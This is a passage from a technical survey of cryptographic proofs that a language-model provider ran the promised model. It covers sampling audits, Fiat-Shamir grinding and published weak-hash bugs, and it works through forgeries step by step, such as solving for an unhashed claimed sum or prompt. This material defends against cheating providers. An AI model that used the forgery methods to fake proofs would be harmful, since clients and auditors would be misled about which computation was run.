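FlashProve-Next takes that many samples from each of three pools: the computation on input tokens, the computation on generated tokens, and the choices of tokens. With a single pool, the samples could all miss a dishonest reply to a long prompt. In Song's example, the prompt has 10,000 tokens and the reply has 500, so the reply accounts for only about 5% of the computation. If a cheaper model wrote the whole reply, 105 samples from one pool would miss the fraud about once in 220 attempts. A live audit would almost certainly catch it, but a grinding provider would quickly find a set of samples that misses it.

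Song's sample counts rise steeply as the bad share falls. The last column below shows how long a provider would have to search if the audit used the default 105 samples, calculated as $(1-\sigma)^{-105}$.

| Bad share to be caught, $\sigma$ | Samples per pool | Samples in all three pools | Average attempts to evade 105 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 315 | $4\times10^{31}$ |
| 0.3 | 205 | 615 | $1.8\times10^{16}$ |
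| 0.2 | 327 | 981 | 15 billion |
| 0.1 | 691 | 2,073 | 64,000 |

Each attempt takes little computation in FlashProve-Next, because the root of the trace includes its own random salt, and a provider can change the salt to get a new challenge without changing the trace. At a billion attempts a second, hiding a bad share of 30% would take about seven months, and hiding 20% would take about 15 seconds. The default setting therefore resists frauds somewhat smaller than the guaranteed half, but not frauds as small as 20%. Song estimates that lowering the threshold to 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1 would multiply the computation needed for proving by about 1.95, 3.1 or 6.6.

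The formula also confirms that sampling is unsuitable for catching a single bad part. If one of 161 parts that take equal computation is bad, $\sigma$ is 1/161 and the formula gives about 11,600 draws. Proving each of the 161 parts once takes far less computation.

Song defends the threshold of one half by arguing that the common ways of saving money spoil most of the computation. In tests on Qwen3-0.6B, running another model or reducing the precision of the weights made at least two thirds of the computation bad. In one exception, the provider skipped every second layer and published zeros as the inputs of the missing operations. Because zero times any weight is zero, nearly all the skipped operations passed their checks. The provider saved 38% of the computation, but only 0.011% of the computation counted as bad, and 105 samples would miss that about 99% of the time.

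In response, Song redefined a bad part as one that fails its own check or depends, up to three steps back, on a part that does. This raises the bad share in the example to at least the 38% that the provider saved. Each sample also takes more work, because the proof must open all those earlier parts, and Song puts the increase at roughly tenfold. The prover that produced the full 315-sample proof of a Qwen3-0.6B reply covered dependencies only one step back.

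### Taking the challenge from outside

If the provider cannot redraw the challenge, far fewer samples are enough. FlashProve-Next has a second mode in which the client or an auditor supplies a random seed after the reply. This mode takes 51 samples from each pool, or 153 in total, and aims for an error of $2^{-20}$ against $2^{30}$ draws. A single draw would need only about 20 samples per pool for the same error. The larger number still makes sense for a guarantee that covers a service's whole life, because a billion dishonest replies with one draw each also give the provider about $2^{30}$ chances.

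The simplest outside source of the challenge is the verifier. In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the provider publishes a commitment to all activations before the verifier picks the layers to check. The verifier then recomputes some entries of those layers from the public weights, allowing a margin for rounding. Verification took 12 milliseconds for LLaMA2-13B.

Baser and colleagues use a verifier that prioritises layers where tampering is most likely to change the output. This choice is predictable, like the Fisher scores in NanoZK, so the verifier checks those layers with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise checks a random selection. They tested this policy against a provider that knows it.

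| Probability $\gamma$ of checking the preferred layers | Attacks that went undetected | Attacks that went undetected and changed the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.82% | 10.62% |
| 0.25 | 22.86% | 6.80% |
| 0.5 | 35.12% | 5.38% |
| 0.75 | 62.70% | 4.16% |
| 1 | 100% | 3.98% |

The best value of $\gamma$ depends on the type of fraud. A client worried about altered answers would choose a high value. But a provider trying to save money may skip work in a layer that hardly affects the output, and random selection catches more of this kind of fraud. All of these rates assume that the verifier chooses what to check after the provider has committed. If the random selection were derived from a hash of the commitment, a provider with a 19.82% chance of evading it would need about five attempts on average.

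Selecting a bad layer does not guarantee detection either, because the verifier checks only some of the layer's entries. If the verifier selects a bad layer with probability $p$, a share $\rho$ of that layer's entries are wrong, and the verifier checks $k$ entries at random, it catches the fraud with probability at least $p\,[1-(1-\rho)^k]$, apart from a negligible chance of the commitment being broken. With $p=0.5$, $\rho=0.01$ and $k=100$, this lower bound is about 32%.

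A verifier's own random choice convinces nobody else, whereas a value from a public beacon, a service that publishes a new random value at fixed times, is more convincing. The parties agree in advance which value to use, and the provider commits before the beacon publishes it. A beacon could also protect VeriLLM, in which the last machine to post its root can work out the shared seed before posting. Hashing the roots together with a beacon value published after the last root is posted would remove that advantage.

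An auditor could instead use a verifiable random function. Only the holder of a secret key can compute such a function, but each output comes with a proof that anyone can check. The auditor applies the function to the provider's commitment, so the auditor cannot choose the output and the provider cannot predict it. A dishonest auditor could still collude with the provider by testing candidate commitments for it in advance. A beacon avoids this because nobody knows its value beforehand.

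Auditors can also sample whole requests. Lim and Yong describe IMMACULATE as using verifiable computation to audit selected requests. Song considers proving at most 1% of replies, because a proof for Qwen3-0.6B takes about 103 times as long as the inference. The provider must commit to every reply before it learns which ones the auditor has selected, or it could run only those honestly. Auditors can combine request sampling with sampling inside each request, but the probabilities multiply, so auditing 1% of requests with a 3/161 chance of catching a false chunk detects about one fraud in 5,400.

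### Why only one commitment per request may count

An outside challenge prevents grinding only if the provider has a single commitment to use with it. Suppose a provider registers ten commitments for one request, waits for the beacon and then presents the commitment with the sample that favours it most. In the GPT-2 setting with ten sampled chunks, each commitment escapes detection with probability 0.35, so at least one of the ten escapes 98.7% of the time. Letting the provider choose among past beacon values has the same effect.

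Lim and Yong therefore set out a strict order of events. The auditor opens a session tied to the model, the request, the answer and the sampling rules. A trusted registration service records exactly one commitment for that session. The auditor sends its random value only after the commitment is recorded, or the parties then wait for the agreed beacon. The record has to show when the commitment became final, because a timestamp on the beacon value alone doesn't establish this. Their software accepts an outside challenge and checks that it is the expected one, but they have not built the registration service.

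In FlashProve-Next's external-seed mode, the server sends a hash at the end of the reply that fixes what it will later prove. The client must save that hash with the request before releasing the seed, and the verifier compares the finished proof with both saved values. In a test of 13 attacks, the verifier rejected proofs in which either value was missing or swapped. The saved values prove the order of events to the client, but an outsider would need independent evidence of when the client received the hash.

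Retries can make grinding possible again. If a provider may report a fault and restart with a new commitment, it can claim a fault whenever the sample is unfavourable. Opening a second session for the same request has the same effect. A retry after a real fault should therefore keep the original commitment and challenge. The mode of FlashProve-Next that needs no outside seed instead allows retries with new challenges and counts each one against the $2^{64}$ queries, which is partly why it needs 315 samples instead of 153.

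Refusals are harder to rule out, because nobody can force a provider to deliver a proof. Suppose a provider falsifies two chunks in every reply from the 70B model. Three samples include at least one of them 3.7% of the time. If the provider withholds those proofs and blames technical problems, every proof it does deliver passes. A service that tolerated a few percent of missing proofs would therefore let this provider cheat on every request. A missing proof must count against the provider, even though honest services sometimes fail too. Song aims for an honest failure rate of about one in a million, so a 3.7% rate of missing proofs would soon be noticeable.

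## What the hash must cover

Grinding works even when the transcript is complete. If the transcript omits a value, a provider can attack faster by deriving the challenge first and then setting that value so that the verifier's equations hold. This attack doesn't depend on luck, so a larger field or more samples won't prevent it.

Any value that the prover can influence and the verifier's checks use must enter the hash before the challenge that tests it is generated. This applies to the statement being proved as well as to the prover's messages. A number that the verifier computes from hashed data does not need to be hashed separately, because the hash has already fixed it.

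### Weak and strong Fiat-Shamir

*How Not to Prove Yourself* (Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi, 2012) named two versions of the transform that earlier papers had not clearly separated. For a statement $x$ and a first message $a$, the weak version computes the challenge as $H(a)$ and the strong version as $H(x,a)$. The earlier soundness bound for provers that choose their own statement holds only for the strong version.

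Schnorr's proof, a standard building block, shows the difference. The prover claims to know the secret exponent $w$ in $X=g^w$, where $g$ is a public element of a group in which nobody can efficiently compute exponents. It sends $A$, receives a challenge $c$ and answers with $z$, and the verifier checks that $g^z=A\,X^c$. If $c=H(A)$, a cheater can pick $A$ and $z$ at random, compute $c$, and then solve for the statement:

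$$X=\left(\frac{g^z}{A}\right)^{1/c}.$$

The check passes even though the cheater does not know the exponent of $X$. If $c=H(X,A)$, the cheater must choose $X$ before learning $c$.

The weak version is safe when the prover cannot choose the statement. Fiat and Shamir's signature, for example, does not hash the card's public numbers, but anyone can compute those from the holder's name, so a forger cannot adjust them. An inference provider has much more control over the statement, because it writes the reply and, for a closed model, also computes the weight commitment.

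Bernhard and colleagues found the weak version in Helios, voting software that a Belgian university had used to elect its president. Colluding administrators could have cast one ballot with any number of votes for a single candidate, along with a proof that the ballot was valid. Adding the missing values to the hash input removes the weakness without slowing the system.

The mistake was still common a decade later. Dao, Miller and colleagues (2023) surveyed open-source code and found 36 weak implementations affecting 12 proof systems. Dao, Grubbs and colleagues (2024), in *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems*, report that more than 75 implementations were examined. They developed full attacks on four systems and showed that a forger could have created unlimited currency in two blockchain protocols. Their general method is to find a public input that the hash omits, fill in the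 rest of the proof arbitrarily, and solve the verifier's equation for that input. In the widely used Plonk system, the verifier's equation is a single linear equation in all the public inputs, so a forger can choose all but one freely.

### A false sum that passes

The same attack works on the earlier sumcheck for $f(x,y)=3x+5y+2xy$ modulo 101. The true sum is 18, the challenges were 7 and 4, and the proof ended with the true claim $f(7,4)=97$. Suppose that the prover now shortens its messages by sending only the slope $b$ of each line. The line's values at 0 and 1 must add up to the current claim $C$, so the verifier can work out the constant as $(C-b)/2$. At a challenge $r$, the next claim is therefore

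$$\frac{C-b}{2}+br=\frac{C+(2r-1)\,b}{2}.$$

Applying this twice, with slopes $b_1$ and $b_2$ and challenges 7 and 4, gives the final claim

$$\frac{C+13\,b_1+14\,b_2}{4}.$$

The honest slopes are 8 and 19, and $(18+104+266)/4=97$, as it should be.

Now suppose that the hash covers the commitment to $f$ and the slopes, but not the claimed sum.

1. The cheater sends the slope 9 instead of 8, and the hash returns 7.
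2. It sends the honest second slope, 19, and the hash returns 4.
3. It solves $(C+117+266)/4=97$ and gets $C=5$.
4. It publishes the claim that the four values of $f$ add up to 5.

The verifier reconstructs the first line as $9X-2$. Its values at 0 and 1 are $-2$ and 7, which add up to 5, and its value at the challenge 7 is 61. The second round is the same as in the honest proof and ends at 97. Every check passes, and the commitment to $f$ is genuine.

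The attack works because the false line $9X-2$ crosses the true line $8X+5$ at the challenge, $X=7$. A prover normally has to fix its whole line before it sees the challenge, so a false line crosses the true one there with probability at most 1/101. Here the hash covers only the slope, so the cheater can learn the challenge first and then shift its line up or down until the two cross at that point.

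Hashing the claimed sum first prevents this. A prover that wants to claim 5 must then hash 5 before it gets any challenge, and changing the sum later changes the challenges. Hashing the sum between the two challenges would be too late, because by then the false sum has already led to the true claim of 61, and the prover can answer any second challenge honestly.

Sending both coefficients would also have prevented the attack, because a hash that includes $8X+5$ already determines the sum. In a sumcheck example in the August draft, Orrù takes both precautions by hashing the sum before the first line and then both coefficients of each line.

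If the hash omits only one number, the cheater has to accept whatever false sum the equation produces. In a large field, the cheater has no realistic chance of getting a sum chosen in advance. But real statements contain many numbers, and the more of them the hash omits, the more of the false statement the cheater can choose.

### Six systems with the same omission

OtterSec found omissions of this kind in six proof systems and published the details in March 2026. Most of the six are zkVMs, which prove that a program ran correctly on given inputs.

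| System | What the hash omitted | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt | claimed sums in its sumchecks | September 2025 | 3 October 2025 |
| Nexus | each component's total in the lookup check | October 2025 | 24 October 2025 |
| Cairo-M | public data, including the program, its input and its output | October 2025 | 31 October 2025 |
| Binius64 | public inputs and outputs | December 2025 | 29 December 2025 |
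| Expander | public inputs | November 2025 | 21 January 2026 |
| Ceno | claimed results of the memory and lookup checks | November 2025 | 5 March 2026 |

Jolt's error resembles the false-sum example, except that a forger has to adjust several claims together by solving a small linear system. Harder equations gave other systems little protection. In Ceno, one of the two equations contains a product of the unknowns, but a forger can solve it with the quadratic formula. In Cairo-M, the public data appear in the denominators of fractions, but a forger can still solve for them. To show that a forger could prove a well-known falsehood, OtterSec challenged readers to forge Jolt and Nexus proofs of a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

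Polyhedra's Expander is the closest of the six to the inference proofs described earlier. It proves arithmetic circuits with the GKR protocol. Its verifier receives the public inputs separately from the proof. Some gates use these inputs, so the verifier computes their contribution at the random point as a weighted sum and subtracts it from the current claim. The weights come from the challenges, but Expander's transcript contained only the polynomial commitment and the sumcheck messages, so the weights did not depend on the public inputs. A forger could choose a false output, compute the challenges, and then solve for public inputs whose weighted sum made the proof pass.

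OtterSec discusses Expander as a prover for circuits in general and gives no neural-network example. The same omission would matter in a GKR proof of a language model, however, because such a proof ends with a claim about the prompt. Suppose, to simplify, that a prompt consists of four tokens numbered 0, 3, 5 and 10, and that the last claim concerns its multilinear extension at the point $(7,4)$. The verifier computes

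$$18\cdot0-21\cdot3-24\cdot5+28\cdot10=97.$$

The prompt 14, 3, 5, 1 gives the same value:

$$18\cdot14-21\cdot3-24\cdot5+28\cdot1=97.$$

If the hash leaves out the prompt, the provider can run one prompt and later show a regulator the same proof with a different prompt. The client would notice because it knows what it sent, but the regulator has only the file from the provider. If the hash includes the prompt, changing the prompt changes the point $(7,4)$ derived from the hash, so the provider has to start again.

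A forger of this kind must find a solution to the equation whose values are all valid token numbers, and not every solution meets that requirement. Binius64 had a similar restriction because its public values are single bits. Its check amounts to one 128-bit equation over hundreds of bits, which typically has many alternative solutions. A long prompt or reply would also allow many solutions.

### Why the mistake recurs

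Each repair took only one or two lines of code. OtterSec gives several reasons why developers keep making the mistake. Academic papers usually describe the live protocol, in which the verifier already has the statement before it sends a challenge. They often don't spell out what to hash, so the programmer has to decide, perhaps without understanding the whole protocol. Proof systems also consist of modules, and the developers of each module may assume that another module does the hashing. Hashing also takes time, so developers are under pressure to skip values that seem safe to omit.

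Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem because they run an honest prover, and changing values at random rarely reveals it either. In the false-sum example, replacing 18 with 20 and keeping the honest slopes gives a final claim of 47 instead of 97, so the verifier rejects the proof even though the sum was never hashed. Only the one value that solves the equation would expose the error. A more direct test is to change a public value and check whether the challenges change.

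Orrù recommends that a single function both write each prover message into the proof and add it to the hash, so that a programmer cannot do one without the other. A programmer can still omit the statement from the hash, because the verifier already has the statement and the proof does not include it. Binius64 already used a similar design when it omitted its public inputs from the hash.

### Prover messages that the hash omits

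The hash must cover the prover's messages as well as the full statement. In June 2025, researchers found an omission of this kind in Solana, a blockchain that lets users hide the amounts they transfer. zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* explains that the sender had to prove that a hidden fee was either the right percentage or the maximum fee, without revealing which. In either-or proofs of this type, the prover picks the challenge for one of the two cases. Solana's program left that number out of the hash that produced a later challenge, so a forger could choose that number last and set any fee, and could thereby create or destroy tokens. Solana's developers disabled the feature and fixed the error with one line of code, and zkSecurity knows of no exploit.

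*The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, by Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov, describes an error found in September 2023 during an audit of a Plonk verifier. To save time, the verifier checked two opening proofs together, multiplying the second by a random number $u$, but it derived $u$ from a hash that included neither proof. A forger could therefore compute $u$, write down false values, and solve two linear equations for opening proofs that the verifier would always accept. Ciobotaru and colleagues warn that programmers may take less care over a challenge like $u$ because only the verifier uses it. The maintainers of the affected library issued a critical security advisory in October 2023.

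*How to fake zero-knowledge proofs, again* (Cortier, Gaudry and Yang, 2020) showed that the Belenios voting system did not use the weak transform but still had a gap that could allow a false proof, though only if the attacker controlled both the voting server and the trustees who decrypt the result.

### What an inference proof must bind

For a language model, the statement has to include everything that determines what the client receives. For each item, the table lists what could go wrong if the statement omitted it.

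| Item | What the provider could do if the proof left it open |
|---|---|
| Weights | run a cheaper model and prove that computation instead |
| Architecture | use the promised weights but skip layers |
| Tokenizer (the rules that turn text into token numbers) | present the same token numbers as different text |
| Prompt, including any hidden instructions | drop part of the conversation, or attach the proof to another one |
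| Reply | change the visible text after computing the challenges |
| Decoding rule | justify an unlikely token by claiming a looser rule afterwards |
| Seed for random choices | choose a reply first and then look for random numbers that produce it |
| Request identifier | answer a new request with an old proof |
| Protocol version | have the proof read under different rounding rules or lookup tables |

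Long or private items can enter the hash as commitments. The verifier should take the expected values from its own records or a trusted register, because checking a file against the prompt and model commitment it supplies would always succeed. Hashing the seed after the provider has written the reply prevents later changes to the seed, but the provider could already have tried several.

Orrù puts some of this information in the session identifier that starts the hash. A program derives the identifier from text that must specify the proof system, the message encodings and the application, and should include a version number. The identifier may stay the same for many proofs, so an application that has to prevent replay can add a counter or a timestamp.

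### A documented list of fields

Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, provide a detailed example for reward models, which score another model's replies and help train it. In their scenario, a marketplace pays workers according to such scores, so a provider could gain from attaching a good score to the wrong request. Their system puts the following into the hash before it derives challenges:

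- a request identifier, computed from the service, the requester, salted hashes of the prompt and response, a one-time random number and the applicable policy
- the commitment to the weights
- an identifier for the numerical configuration, which fixes the rounding scales, lookup tables and permitted ranges
- an identifier for the verifier software
- the proof tasks in their fixed order, with the related commitments and prover messages

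The hash must cover the configuration because rounding can change the result. Across 12 combinations of model size and text length, the integer version ranked 93.5% to 99% of reply pairs the same way as the original model. A provider that could switch configurations after the fact could therefore sometimes reverse a ranking.

This list doesn't need the decoding rule or seed that a chat service requires, because a reward model returns a score and does not sample text.

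To see what happens without these fields, Liao and colleagues built a simpler system that proves only the computation and its output. In tests on two small models, it rejected altered proofs and wrong scores, but accepted proofs with a substituted request identifier, configuration, weight commitment, verifier identifier or task order. It also accepted an old proof for a new request. A reduced version of VRMaaS rejected all eight attacks. The full system, tested at three settings, rejected all 39 altered proofs and accepted the three valid ones. The comparison shows only what this baseline left out, since other general proof systems could include the same fields, as Liao and colleagues note.

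These tests show that the verifier checks each field, but not that every field enters the hash early enough, because a simple substitution also fails against a weak transcript, as the change from 18 to 20 did. The paper's description of the hashing order, which follows the strong transform, is better evidence that the fields enter early enough.

Binding the request adds little overhead to a proof. The identifier takes 32 bytes, while a complete proof took 50 to 206 seconds to produce for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and auditors needed about 2 to 5 seconds to check it.

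The system's proof starts from the first layer's input activations, which the requester or a front-end program may prepare, so it does not cover the steps that turn text into those activations. The request identifier contains a hash of the prompt, but nothing proves that the activations came from that prompt. A provider could put the hash of the client's prompt in the identifier and run the model on different text. Hashing a value prevents later changes to it, but the verifier must also check that the computation used it. Lim and Yong's audit does this for the prompt by always checking the first chunk.

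### Committed weights and advertised weights

Even a proof that binds every item in the table ties the output only to the committed weights, not to any external reference model (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026, *Hollow-LLM Attack*).

For an open model, a client or auditor can check the commitment by downloading the published weights and recomputing it. For a closed model, Liao and colleagues assume that the model's publisher registers the commitment and that users accept only registered ones. This protects against a reseller that substitutes a cheaper model, because the reseller doesn't control the register. If the publisher also runs the service, registration only prevents it from changing the weights without changing the commitment.

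That can still be useful if someone else tests the model. An evaluator could require every answer in a safety test or benchmark to come with a proof under the same weight commitment. A client who receives a reply with a proof under that commitment would then know that the reply came from the weights the evaluator tested, whatever name the provider gives them.

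## Long replies generated token by token

The prover must add the reply to the transcript before hashing the transcript to get a challenge that tests the reply. A language model writes its reply one token at a time, but the prover can wait until the reply is complete, so a proof of a 4,000-token reply does not need 4,000 rounds.

### One pass over a finished reply

Suppose the prompt is $x$ and the reply is $y_1,\dots,y_T$. The reply is correct if, at every position $t$, the decoding rule picks $y_t$ given $x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}$. Once the reply is complete, one parallel pass can test every position. If the rule is deterministic and all $T$ tests pass, token-by-token generation would have produced the same text, because it would have started with $y_1$, therefore continued with $y_2$, and so on.

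A wrong token does not invalidate the tests after it. If $y_{300}$ is wrong, test 300 fails, but test 301 still compares $y_{301}$ with the token the model would choose given the preceding text, including the wrong token.

The pass takes about as much arithmetic as generation did. Wang and colleagues explain that it saves time because the GPU can process many positions at once instead of spending most of its time fetching the weights for each new token. Their figure of about 1% of the generation time fits a server that handles one request at a time. When Solberg ran the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B this way, reading a 4,096-token prompt took 0.3 milliseconds per token and writing took 36 milliseconds, 120 times as long. With 32 requests at once, each fetch of the weights already serves 32 tokens, and writing took only about eight times as long as reading. Re-running a long reply on a server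 this busy would therefore take about an eighth of the original time.

Sable proves this single pass. For a prompt of $P$ tokens and a reply of $G$ tokens, the pass covers $P+G-1$ positions, because the last token of the reply is not an input to the model. The number of rounds grows slowly because each sumcheck needs only one more round when the text doubles. A proof draws about 506,000 challenges for 4,096 tokens and about 825,000 for 16,384 tokens, which is 1.6 times as many challenges for four times the text.

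### When to draw the challenge

A provider could also draw a challenge after every token, so that the client gets evidence while the reply is arriving, but this makes the audit much weaker. Suppose the provider falsifies one of the seven blocks at every token, and the audit checks one random block per token. Each check misses the false block with probability 6/7, but a live verifier would almost certainly catch the fraud within 4,000 tokens. If a hash supplies each challenge right after the provider commits to that token, the provider can retry each token separately until the check misses the false block, like the impostor in the forty-round protocol.

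| When the hash supplies challenges | Number of challenges | Average attempts needed to pass every check |
|---|---|---|
| After each token | 4,000 | 4,667 |
| After every 100 tokens | 40 | 200 million |
| After every 500 tokens | 8 | $2\times10^{34}$ |
| After the whole reply | 1 | about $10^{268}$ |

The audit checks 4,000 blocks in every row. If each token has its own challenge, the provider needs about 1.17 attempts per token, and a client watching the reply arrive would hardly notice the delay.

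Segments can work if each one has enough samples to be secure by itself. At the default of 315 samples in FlashProve-Next, 40 segments would need 12,600. Separate challenges would limit a cheaper model to writing almost half of each segment, whereas a single challenge for the whole reply would let it write almost half of the tokens in a row, including the entire conclusion. The transcript of each segment must also include a commitment to the earlier activations that its tokens use, because otherwise the provider could start every segment from invented activations.

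An early challenge does the most damage when it determines what the verifier will check later. Suppose a hash of the prompt and the first 100 tokens selects 105 positions in the remaining 3,900. The provider then knows those positions before it writes the remaining tokens. It can use the model's tokens at those 105 positions and its own at the other 3,795, with no search and no risk of being caught. Full proofs have the same problem with their random evaluation points. A provider that knew the point before it wrote the last tokens could search for tokens that give the right value there, as with the substituted prompt in the GKR example.

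FlashProve-Next avoids this by hashing the full visible reply before it selects anything. The hash also covers a commitment to the hidden reasoning and to the list of generation steps, so the provider cannot change those afterwards either. Song numbers the steps in one sequence across hidden reasoning, visible text and tool calls, and can sample any of them. Sable's statement also includes a hash of the reply, and its prover commits to the values of every layer before it draws the first lookup challenge.

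### Streaming, cancelled replies and conversations

Most services stream their replies, so the client has the text before the challenge exists and would notice if the provider changed a visible token. The provider can still change a salt or a hidden token after the stream ends, so streaming does not prevent grinding.

A provider can also end a reply too early. Every token in a truncated reply can be correct, so a proof that checked only the tokens would not detect the truncation. Solberg therefore makes the stopping rule part of the statement being proved. The last token must be a stop token unless the reply has reached the agreed maximum length, and no earlier token may be one. According to Solberg, FlashProve has no such rule and accepts a truncated reply as complete.

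In FlashProve-Next, a client that cancels a reply sends the number of tokens it received and their hash, and the provider proves only those tokens. Song allows an empty reply in three cases: the token budget ran out before the first token, a public code indicates that a separate filter blocked the request, or the client cancelled before any tokens arrived.

Conversations add a history that the client may not be able to read. At turn 5 the model's input can include hidden reasoning from turns 1 to 4, which some services give to the client in encrypted form and receive back with the next request. To stop the provider from substituting another history, Song links the turns by hashes. After turn $i$, the provider publishes

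$$S_i=H(\text{model},\text{session},i,S_{i-1},H(\text{request}_i),H(\text{reply}_i),H(\text{history}_i),r_i),$$

where $r_i$ is a random number that hides the contents (the formula leaves out a few fixed labels). The proof for turn $i+1$ opens $S_i$ and shows that the model read exactly the history it commits to. A verifier who checks the proof and the link at every turn has checked the whole conversation.

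The client receives $S_i$ with the reply, but $S_i$ contains a hash of the reply. Song resolves this circularity by hashing only the reply's core, which holds the text and the usage counts. The rest of the reply is an envelope for the fields that the proof system adds.

The links cannot show which turn is the latest. A provider could continue from $S_3$ as if turns 4 and 5 had never happened, and every link would still be valid. The client has to keep the latest value it verified and compare it with the one in the next proof.

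Earlier turns can also still be sampled. A provider may reuse stored activations from them to save time, but those turns count at full weight in each later proof. At each turn, Song hashes only what is new instead of rehashing the whole history. In a 20-turn test that reached 18,506 tokens, this took less than a second at the last turn, compared with 9 to 26 seconds for hashing everything.

### Changing one token

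Because each token depends on all the tokens before it, one false token can change a whole reply. Suppose a client asks whether a contract allows early termination and the model would start its answer with "Yes". The provider replaces this token with "No" and lets the model generate the remaining 3,999 tokens, which may well justify the "No". Only the first of the 4,000 tokens violates the decoding rule, since each later token follows it given the text before that token. The activations are also correct, because the provider ran the promised weights on the altered text.

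The table shows how well random draws find a few altered tokens in such a reply. The last two columns give the number of draws needed to limit the provider's chance of success to $2^{-40}$.

| Altered tokens | Chance that 105 draws miss them all | Average attempts when grinding | Draws needed with a fresh external challenge | Draws needed against $2^{64}$ attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 1.03 | 110,900 | 288,300 |
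| 4 | 90.0% | 1.11 | 27,700 | 72,100 |
| 40 | 34.8% | 2.9 | 2,760 | 7,170 |

If the provider alters 1% of the tokens, 105 samples miss all 40 altered tokens with probability 0.35, so the provider can hide them in about three attempts. Preventing this would take about 7,170 samples, which is more than the number of tokens in the reply.

These figures are so high partly because independent draws can repeat a position. If the verifier used a fresh external challenge to choose 1,990 different positions, each of the 40 altered tokens would go unchecked about half the time, and all 40 would go unchecked with probability about $2^{-40}$. To keep that probability across $2^{64}$ attempts, the verifier would need to check about 3,320 different positions out of 4,000. To be certain of finding a single altered token, it would need to check all 4,000.

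Checking every token choice in a long reply would add billions of committed values to a sampled proof. To check one choice, FlashProve-Next has to recompute the model's scores for all 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary. Song aims for 13 to 24 committed values per vocabulary entry, or 2 to 3.6 million per checked token and 8 to 15 billion for 4,000 tokens. The entire 315-sample proof of a Qwen3-0.6B reply had 5.25 billion.

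Even that would not be enough, because the provider could commit to a made-up final activation that leads the decoding rule to the token it wants. The choice would then pass its check, and the fraud would be one false block among hundreds of thousands, which the samples of the computation would almost certainly miss. Only a proof of every step rules this out, and checking the choices adds little work to such a proof. At temperature zero, Sable compares the chosen token's score with every other score, which takes about 600 million lookups for 4,000 tokens, compared with 108 billion for a whole 4,096-token proof.

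Song lists small changes to the output among the things FlashProve-Next does not protect against, because a provider that makes them has already run the full computation. This exclusion is reasonable if the aim is to stop providers from saving money, but it leaves users unprotected against a provider or intruder that wants to change the model's output. The exception is a reply in a prescribed format, such as a JSON form, where the proof checks at every step that the format allows the token. Even then, the answer in a yes-or-no field could be changed, because the format allows both.

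### Many acceptable replies

At temperature zero, the decoding rule always picks the highest-scoring token, so each prompt has one correct reply. At a positive temperature, the rule picks tokens at random, so many replies are acceptable. If 40 positions have two plausible tokens each, there are at least $2^{40}$ replies, about a trillion, each with its own hash and therefore its own challenge. If the proof allowed any plausible token, a provider could still grind after the salts were removed from the transcript, by varying the last few words and reusing all the work before them.

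The provider may also care more about controlling the reply than the challenge. Suppose the model recommends the provider's own product in 10% of its replies to some question. A provider that generates replies until it gets such a recommendation needs ten on average, and it can then prove the chosen reply honestly. Every token follows the rule, so the verifier would find nothing wrong however many samples it checked. To prevent this, the protocol has to keep the provider from choosing the random numbers used to generate the reply.

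Sable does this with a nonce, a random value that the client sends with the request. Apart from a fixed label, Solberg computes the seed as

$$r=\text{SHA-256}\big(\text{nonce}\,\|\,\text{weight commitment}\,\|\,\text{SHA-256}(x)\,\|\,\text{policy}\big),$$

where the policy sets the temperature, the maximum length and the stop tokens. A hash of $r$ and $t$ gives a 30-bit number for token $t$. If three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, numbers in the first half of the range select the first token, those in the next 30% the second, and the rest the third. The nonce, prompt, weights and policy therefore determine the whole reply. The reply itself does not enter the seed, so the provider cannot change the seed by changing the text.

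The provider can still refuse to return a reply it dislikes by reporting an error and waiting for the client to try again with a new nonce. In the product example, it would need nine refusals on average to get a reply it wants. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals for each prompt, or send nonces only to a server that has committed to answering. Retrying with the old nonce would also remove the advantage, because it would give the same reply.

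If the proof is meant for a third party, the client's control of the nonce is also a problem. With an open model, a client could try a million nonces on its own computer, find one that produces a rare and embarrassing reply, and send that nonce to the provider. The proof would be valid, but it would not show how often the model gives such replies.

FlashProve-Next instead combines a secret sampling key with nonces from both sides. The model commitment includes the key, so the provider cannot switch keys between requests. The client's nonce prevents the provider from reusing an old reply and its proof. The server adds its own random nonce and sends it at the start of the stream. Song includes this second nonce because a client could otherwise learn about the model's hidden scores by repeating its own nonce and studying the replies.

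However, the provider has the key and chooses the server's nonce, so it can see the effect of a nonce before sending it. Steering the first token this way takes almost no work, because the model's scores after the prompt do not depend on the nonce. One run of the model is enough for any number of attempts, and each attempt takes about 300 hash calls. Forcing a first token that has a 1% probability takes about 100 attempts, or 30,000 hash calls. Steering a token deep in the reply takes much more work, because each attempt has to generate all the text before it. Song also declares this kind of grinding out of scope.

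A server could give up this freedom by publishing a hash of its nonce before it receives the request and revealing the nonce only afterwards. Neither side could then choose the combined result, although the server could still refuse to answer.

### Activations that differ in the last bits

Floating-point rounding depends on the order of operations. If a machine keeps only three digits, $(100+0.4)+0.4$ gives 100, because each sum rounds back down, but $100+(0.4+0.4)$ gives 101. A GPU may add numbers in a different order when the batch size or the hardware changes. The same model can therefore produce activations that differ in their last bits when it processes the same text twice, and the hashes of those activations are then completely different.

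A verifier who re-runs the model therefore cannot simply compare Merkle roots. If a provider loses its trace and generates the reply again, it gets a new root and a new challenge, and an outsider cannot distinguish this honest repetition from grinding. When two tokens have almost the same score, a change in the last bits can also reverse their order and change the rest of the reply.

One solution is to replace the model with an exact integer version that always gives the same result. Sable depends on this because its prover computes each layer's values three times instead of storing the trace of a long text, which would take several terabytes. The values must be identical each time, or the openings would not match the commitments.

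The integer version is less accurate than the original. Solberg tested three models on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and measured their perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

| Model | Same top token as the original | Increase in perplexity | Points lost on MMLU | Points lost on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3% | 8.3% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
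| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 6.6% | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.7% | 1.9% | 1.6 | 1.4 |

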